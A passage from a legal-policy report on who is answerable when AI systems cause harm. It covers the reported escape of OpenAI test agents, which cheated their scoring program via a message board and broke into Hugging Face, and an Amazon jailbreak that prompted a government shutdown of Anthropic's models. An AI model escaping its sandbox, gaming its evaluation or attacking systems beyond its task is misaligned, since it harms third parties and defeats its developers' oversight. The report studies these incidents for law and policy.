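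Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that chatbots multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

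This is evidence that practical skill was still a serious obstacle for novices using the models of mid-2025. It's much weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because only nine people finished the core sequence and the trial could have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The pooled range runs from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling of success. The trial also can't show how later models would affect a novice's success.

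Developers have been more cautious than the trial's main result might suggest. In May 2025 Anthropic put its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent that July and with GPT-5 in August, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that either could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies were assessing their own products, and their precautions do not establish that the models are dangerous. They ran the tests and acted on them voluntarily, and a competitor could decide to do neither.

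The controls on materials are also incomplete, which weakens the case for relying on them whatever the evidence about novices shows. If screening is the right place to intervene, Congress still has to require it of every seller, including sellers whose customers take no federal money, so a defender of the present approach is in effect asking for a different new statute.

Even universal screening would work best against sequences that the government or industry already recognizes as dangerous, and a more capable model might help someone with an agent that is not on any list. Punishment may not deter an attacker who expects to die, and like a takedown notice, it would come too late to stop a contagious disease. A test before release could give warning in time but would not stop someone who relied on a foreign model or a textbook, so testing and screening would work better together than either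 would alone.

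## Who is answerable when an AI system does harm on its own?

When an AI system breaks into a computer network that nobody told it to attack, there may be no person who meant to do harm, as there is in the case of the home-made biological weapon. Nobody can prosecute or sue software, so either the company that built or ran it is answerable, or nobody is. The federal hacking law as it stands probably does not cover the company. State negligence law may, but only if someone sues, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

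### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. In July 2026 OpenAI tested its agents' hacking ability with exercises on machines that it meant to isolate from the internet. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face in search of something useful, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

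According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents began exploiting Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The company did not know whose agent it was and had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. OpenAI connected this to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

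METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to the hacking exercises.

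Two facts bear on OpenAI's responsibility. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk hacking, in order to measure their full ability. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team had also seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's August account, the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board.

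The METR investigators agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour. They did not assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate or check OpenAI's report. The public account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

Other breaches have come to light since. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had broken into three organizations during tests, two of which had not noticed. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes an attack in May on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026).

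### Does the federal hacking law apply?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. A "protected computer" under the Act is in practice any computer connected to the internet. The relevant parts of section 1030 of Title 18 are:

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Access a protected computer without authorization and obtain information | Intentional access |
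| (a)(4) | Access one without authorization to further a fraud and obtain something of value | Knowing access, with intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Transmit a program, code or command that damages one | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Access one without authorization and damage it | Intentional access and reckless damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Access one without authorization and cause damage and loss | Intentional access; none stated for the damage |
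| (g) | Gives victims of a violation the right to sue | Same as for the violation |

The conduct plainly fits (a)(2), because the agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission and took information. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September that the published reports would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Johnson (2026) quotes him in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* and explains why the replacement matters. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorized. A company normally commits a crime through its employees, and no OpenAI employee seems to have known that the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted its agents to break into software, but only the software in the exercises.

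The fraud provision, (a)(4), fits poorly because the agents were trying to trick a scoring program that OpenAI itself ran, and OpenAI gained nothing from it.

Under (a)(5)(A), prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI meant to cause damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage. But Porsche had deliberately sent the update to the customer's car, whereas OpenAI did not deliberately send anything to Hugging Face.

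Lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr think (a)(5)(B) is more promising. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026; republished by Mondaq, 2026) suggest that a prosecutor could call it reckless to set a very capable model to exploit software with its safeguards off and any internet access, even restricted. That may well be right, but recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, so the argument works only if a court treats starting the agents as intentionally accessing whatever they later entered. The same obstacle applies to (a)(5)(C), which requires no fault as to the damage.

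The best precedent for the prosecution is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the internet and disabled computers at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to do any damage. Schneier, a security expert, asks how OpenAI's case differs, since Morris's program was also an experiment that escaped. One difference is that Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI was trying to keep its agents away from them.

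Above the Law, a legal news site, compares OpenAI's test to a crash test, in which taking the brakes off a car is part of the procedure and not a crime. The comparison is less reassuring if a company's agents have already escaped a test environment, as OpenAI's had in late May. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident can claim it didn't know what its agents might do. For OpenAI, much would depend on which employees knew about the earlier incidents, because courts disagree about whether prosecutors can combine what different employees knew.

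Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed, according to Khaleej Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases involving AI agents, but it did not change what prosecutors have to prove.

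Another dispute is over who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work. Ropes & Gray's *Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means for Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from a recent case about a shopping agent that the answer may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts the other company's servers. This distinction would matter for ordinary commercial agents, which act for a customer, but it would not help OpenAI much here, because OpenAI was running its own agents without a customer.

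Hugging Face could in principle sue under subsection (g), which usually requires at least $5,000 in losses within a year, but it would have to prove that OpenAI violated one of the criminal provisions. The subsection also bars suits over negligent software design, so showing that OpenAI had built its agents carelessly would not be enough to win under the Act. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action for now, although he wanted some way to hold developers accountable.

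### The lawsuits, and the bills to change the Act

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the first known lawsuit over the incident on 29 September. Its founder decided that somebody should sue after Hugging Face declined to and Nvidia agreed to buy the company, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The group relies on California's hacking law, invoked through the state's unfair competition law. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without authorization, and isn't asking for damages.

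A California statute in force since January 2026 may help. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the statute's central rule, that a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This removes one defense for OpenAI, but the nonprofit still has to prove the rest of its claim. Its case is also harder because the agents did not hack the nonprofit itself. It argues that it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". As of 1 October, the court had not set a date for a first hearing, according to Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026).

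California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a firmer right to sue, and he sued OpenAI on 16 November. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes a complaint that accuses OpenAI of inadequate safety procedures and misleading statements. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement might prevent that account from emerging.

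Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. A company that knowingly ran an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone at the company meant to enter the victim's computer, which is where the case against OpenAI is weakest.

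OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing them for that ability. A trial under the bill would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, which looks much more like a negligence case than a traditional hacking prosecution. It's fair to ask whether executives should face prison on that basis, because criminal law usually requires more than carelessness.

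Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its analysis, and it will expire with the others when the new Congress begins in January. The CLAIM Act, drafted by Representative Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It was still a draft as of 7 October (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, covers shutting AI systems down but not who pays for the harm they do.

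### Did anyone have to report it?

Neither of the two federal regimes that might seem to require a report gave OpenAI a clear duty to tell the government that its agents had attacked someone else.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 would require organizations to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, but only once the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for that rule and then aimed for May 2026. The duty would then fall on the organization whose systems the attackers had damaged or disrupted. Hugging Face might have to report, if the rule covered companies like it. OpenAI might have to report the damage to its own network, since the agents also gained control of part of it. But the Act does not require a company to report that its software has broken into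 someone else's network.

The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was a public company in July 2026. If OpenAI had been, it would have had to consider how the incident affected its business. An incident can have little effect on a company's finances and still be an alarming sign of what its models can do. The rule could also let a large developer stay silent about a near miss that did no damage.

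Neither regime, then, required OpenAI to make its disclosure on 21 July, although California requires developers to report some such incidents to the state. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, but two of Anthropic's three victims learned of the breaches only because Anthropic reviewed its test records after OpenAI's disclosure. A federal duty to report the loss of control of a model could have applied as early as late May, when OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet. It would have worked only if the employees who saw this had recognized it as reportable and told the right people.

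### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that covers most of the economy, including AI companies. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

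Suppose a developer advertises that it tests its models only in secure isolation, but its own records show that they have repeatedly escaped. The commission could bring a deception case without proving that anyone at the company intended a hack. If the developer had promised nothing, the commission could argue that running dangerous tests without proper containment was unfair. Because the law covers practices "likely to cause" injury, the commission need not always wait for an injury to occur.

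The commission can also investigate without having been harmed itself. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, point out that agencies can demand documents and act on systemic risks that no individual could sue over. This gives the commission an advantage over the nonprofit in San Francisco. Myrow reported on 17 November that the commission had opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. She noted that such investigations can take years and mentioned no resulting charges.

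Nuclear regulations specify what tests a reactor operator must run and how much risk may remain, but the FTC Act sets no such safety standard for AI developers. The law on deception may even favour the company that promises least, since a detailed safety plan gives the commission more statements to check than a slogan does. Deciding whether a practice is unfair requires judging its injury and benefits in each case, which is hard to do for a disaster that has never happened.

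The commission has used the same powers for years against companies with poor data security, and the results suggest how effective they might be for AI. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that lax security could be an unfair practice. But in 2018 another court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it told the company to make its security reasonable without saying how. An order on AI would therefore have to name specific containment measures, which the commission would first have to work out. It would bind only the company that received it. The commission generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair practices, though it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an order.

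Sharma and Rozenshtein add that a new administration can reverse an agency's priorities, that agencies struggle to hire experts, and that courts increasingly want Congress to authorize major policies explicitly. States have similar consumer laws and may use them sooner. Fifteen states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, and Alabama has opened its own investigation, according to MLex (2026).

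### Negligence, defective products and dangerous activities

Most American law on who pays for accidents is common law, which state judges develop case by case. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused foreseeable harm. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that civil suits over rogue agents would most likely depend on this test.

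Hugging Face would have a fairly good case against OpenAI, whose agents had already reached the internet in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI could answer that nobody had foreseen the exact route the agents took. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a law article on injuries caused by autonomous agents, argues that courts should reject this kind of defence, because a harm can be foreseeable even when the route to it is new or obscure. Calo expects the defence to weaken with every incident.

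Many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which is a less obvious obstacle. If a rogue agent crashes a hospital's systems and a patient dies, the family has a familiar kind of claim, but if a thousand companies lose a week's business because of the agent, many of them may have no negligence claim.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face in the course of his work, OpenAI would be liable even if it had supervised him carefully. When an AI agent does the same thing, the victim has to show that people at the company were at fault. A company that replaces employees with agents may therefore reduce its liability without reducing the harm.

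Product liability might avoid this problem, because a seller can be liable for a dangerously defective product even if the seller was careful. Hawley calls AI agents products for this reason. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that product liability law developed around physical goods and that software agents complicate it. It also may not cover the Hugging Face case, because it generally applies to things a company sells or distributes, and the model that did most of the hacking was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A catastrophe that began inside a laboratory could fall outside product liability for the same reason.

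Courts impose strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, for a few abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The activity must usually create a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil has proposed treating advanced AI development this way. He argues that negligence law works best when a court can identify a precaution the company should have taken. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, so a developer might follow every accepted practice and still create a large risk. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm anyway and so would have a reason to consider whether to build the model at all.

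One objection to strict liability is that it could discourage useful work, because a developer would pay for every harm its model causes without collecting all the benefits. If a model speeds up vaccine research, for example, most of the gain goes to patients. Courts might also hesitate to put a technology that millions of people use every day in the same category as dynamite. Florida has nevertheless included strict liability, along with negligence and public nuisance, in a suit over ChatGPT's safety, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

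Contracts can also shift some liability. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term may determine whether the provider or the customer pays, but it does not bind a third party whose computers the agent attacks.

### Is the common law enough for now?

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, sees no need for new liability laws in the next few years, and perhaps much longer. In *Be It Enacted*, a legislative proposal in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he reasons that courts already apply ordinary liability law to AI systems, whereas a federal statute known as Section 230 has long shielded internet services from many claims. He also expects that detailed government rules on how to reduce the risks would cause more problems than they solved.

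Relying on the common law has considerable advantages. A court can decide what reasonable care required after hearing evidence about a particular accident, so it does not have to predict how the technology will develop. Damages rise with the harm, so a developer whose models cause more harm pays more. The common law also has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's 50-casualty threshold, so it can apply to a single death.

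Besides liability, Ball supports a federal duty on the biggest developers to disclose how they test for and reduce the risk of models helping with hacking or biology. He considers that risk large enough to justify the duty. But common law develops only when someone brings a case, and his disclosure rule would only partly fix that weakness. The Hugging Face incident, which happened after he wrote, illustrates the problem. The facts were unusually public and the victim had a plausible claim, but it decided not to sue. Companies in the same industry often have commercial reasons to stay on good terms, and if a series of breaches ended in cooperation agreements, the standard of care would stay as vague as before.

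### When the harm is bigger than the company

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets runs a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to the public is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. If the disaster happens and the courts work perfectly, the company still can't pay more than $100 billion, so its own expected payment is 0.1% of that, or $100 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It gets worse as harms become larger and rarer, even if the expected loss stays the same:

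| Harm | Chance | Expected loss to the public | Expected payment by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | 1% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | $1 billion | $10 million |

Suppose a safeguard costing $300 million would remove the trillion-dollar risk. It would be a bargain for the public, which would avoid an expected loss of $1 billion. But the company would save only $100 million in expected damages, so liability alone would not give it enough reason to buy the safeguard. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because the company can't pay more than its assets, whether or not a court has to find it negligent. The gap may be larger in practice, because much of a developer's value lies in its share price, which would probably collapse after such a disaster.

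One reply is that companies respond to more than expected damages. Executives would lose their jobs and reputations long before the company finished paying its creditors, and most of them presumably don't want to kill anyone. The precautions that prevent a $10 million breach, such as proper isolation of test machines, may also prevent a trillion-dollar one. This argument is reasonable for agents that escape from tests, but less convincing for dangers that aren't preceded by smaller incidents, such as a model that helps someone start a pandemic the first time anyone asks it to.

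Another answer is compulsory insurance, which Weil supports. If the law required the company to insure the $900 billion it could not pay, a fair premium would be 0.1% of that, or $900 million. Together with the $100 million it already expects to pay, the company would face the full $1 billion, most of it before anything went wrong. A safeguard that halved the risk would cut the premium by $450 million, provided the insurer could verify that it worked.

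The insurance requirement would have to be enormous to have this effect. Requiring $10 billion in coverage would protect people harmed by a small developer, but a company with $100 billion could pay a claim of that size anyway, so the requirement would do nothing about a trillion-dollar claim. No insurer could pay a trillion-dollar claim from its own capital, and insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to use in setting a price.

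The nuclear industry has a shared pool to which every reactor operator must contribute after a serious accident, which partly solves the problem of a single operator being unable to pay for all the harm it causes. If five AI developers with $100 billion each did the same, victims could collect up to $500 billion. But the developer at fault would still lose no more than its own $100 billion. The pool would change that developer's behaviour only if the other four, who could also lose up to $100 billion each, were able to inspect its work or charge it more for taking risks.

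Weil's most distinctive proposal is to make companies pay extra for near misses, while they still have the money. In the example, the company's expected payment falls $900 million short of the expected harm. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident that a court can deal with. Punitive damages of $18 billion for that accident would close the gap, because 5% of $18 billion is $900 million. The company could afford to pay, and it would have a reason to fix the problem before the catastrophe.

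American courts would not award such a sum today. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that few awards above nine times the actual damages will satisfy the Constitution. If a breach cost its victim $10 million, nine times that would be $90 million, still 200 times too small. Congress could instead set a fine by statute, which would probably face looser constitutional limits. Someone would still have to estimate how likely the accident was to become a catastrophe, and that estimate could change the fine by billions of dollars.

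Penalties that large would also strengthen a developer's incentive not to look for problems. Anthropic might never have searched its test records if each breach it found could have cost it billions of dollars, unless another law had required it to search and report the results.

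## Can the government stop a dangerous model with existing powers?

The federal government can already stop a model before it does harm, at least briefly, whereas a court can make the developer pay only afterwards. On 12 June 2026, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every user worldwide within hours. But Lutnick had to use export law, which governs what foreigners may receive, and lawyers dispute whether it covers the use of an AI model. The government's other powers are better suited to gathering information than to stopping a model, and its arrangements for testing models before release are voluntary.

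### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for "national defense", a term whose definition Congress has repeatedly widened. In October 2023 President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 to make AI companies report on their largest models. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose details of their training and safety tests. The order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 computing operations, which the FRONTIER Act now uses.

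According to the Institute for Law & AI, companies had to tell the Commerce Department about a model's training and security, who held its weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The duty began when a company showed that it intended to build such a model.

By the end of January 2024, the Commerce Department was demanding reports, apparently under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". That September it proposed a rule to set a quarterly reporting schedule but never finished it.

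Critics argued that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The institute considers both arguments weak, and the first seems irrelevant because a duty to report restricts very little. A better objection is that Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of particular industries (it last surveyed AI in 1994), whereas the 2023 order required reports indefinitely. The order ended before any court ruled on it.

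In the earlier example, a developer's own tests showed that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the model was over the order's threshold, the company would have had to send Commerce that result. It could still have released the model the next day, because the order set no limit on risk and gave nobody the power to block a release.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. A later president could restore the duty just as quickly if Section 705 is in force. The section is not permanent, and Congress's 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025.

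Other parts of the Act could in theory do more. Title I lets the president put some contracts ahead of others and allocate materials. The institute describes how the government might ration chips to developers that meet safety conditions, or order a careless developer to do other work first. It thinks this unlikely, since no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

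Section 708 may be more practical. It protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, so rival developers could agree to share information about dangerous capabilities or to slow the growth of their training runs. Part of the antitrust exemption for AI that some senators wanted in this year's defence bill may already exist. The government can't use section 708 to force a company to join an agreement.

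### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

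Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told federal officials, including the Treasury secretary, about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

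Accounts differ on what followed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays Sacks's view that the export order was a reluctant last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

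Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence, without publishing a rule. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that this one was far broader, because it applied to every foreign national anywhere.

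Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Foreign person" covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so it included some of Anthropic's own engineers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not mention the jailbreak.

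Anthropic had about ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well. Its older models stayed available. Commerce then undid the order in two steps:

| Lutnick's letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person or destination | Licence needed for any foreign person or destination |
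| 26 June | No licence needed for approved organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own | No change |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |

According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the approved list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In the second letter, Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

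In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

It is doubtful that the jailbreak justified the order. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic has a stake in that finding, but outsiders with access to the same models could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also said in an open letter that the threat was overstated. Sacks, however, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, but the government has not published evidence for this.

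The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes the episode harder to judge. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but Commerce had published no standard that could have shown it wasn't.

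### Is using a model an export?

Export law plainly applies if Anthropic sends a copy of Fable 5 abroad. It also applies to a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The dispute is over whether Anthropic makes either kind of export when the model answers a question from someone in Paris, because the model stays on a server and only the answer is sent.

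Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes a model's weights from its answers. Export law fits the weights best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees and might bar some of the researchers who could fix the jailbreak.

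A more inventive approach would treat the model's answers as the controlled export. The export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer explaining how to run a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the models rather than particular answers and did not identify any controlled item the answers would help make.

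The Commerce Department's past statements weigh against treating access to a model as an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website at the end of June. In a 2016 rule, the department added that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

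Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. If access lets a foreign company copy much of what a model can do, it is more plausible to treat that access as a transfer of the technology.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program, the form a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't turn every conversation with a model into an export. The comparison is good, though it would weaken if distillation became much easier than reconstructing source code.

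In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. The bill isn't conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt, but together with the three opinions it makes Commerce's position hard to defend.

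Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, went further and wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. If he is right, Anthropic could have left Fable 5 running and only kept its foreign employees from accessing the weights. The company had ninety minutes to decide and faced a threat of prosecution, which probably explains why it did not try this. An order like this can take a model offline even if a court would later find the order unlawful.

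### The provisions Lutnick cited

One of the two provisions behind the letter, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets Commerce require a licence when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with such hacking ability could plausibly help foreign spies, but it finds no precedent for using this risk to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. Britain's prime minister asked for an exemption, and Trump refused.

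The other provision comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It helps Commerce more than some of its critics acknowledge. The U.S. Code gives "informing a person that a license is required for export" as an example of an interim control, and Lutnick did exactly that. But the controls are for technology that the government has already identified through a separate procedure, which includes a public comment period. Anthropic had released the models three days before the letter, which left no time for comment on them.

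On 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his authority and evidence (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, from Rep. Liccardo's office). They asked whether Commerce had followed the required procedure and whether it had measured other companies' models against the same standard. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later.

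According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, acknowledged at a House hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter. He said the law did not require them to, because is-informed letters do not go through the export licensing process. That may be correct about letters in general, but it doesn't explain how Commerce had identified these models as an emerging technology. Kessler also denied that a phone call from Amazon was the basis for the order and said the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risk.

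A company has limited recourse against an export control decision. The U.S. Code largely exempts the government's export control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency for reasoning badly or skipping public comment. The company would probably have to show that the Commerce Department had gone beyond the export statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder.

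One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the export statute, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. The company has employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. It dropped the case once the model was available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No court therefore ruled on Commerce's theory, and the department can use it again.

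### Emergency economic powers

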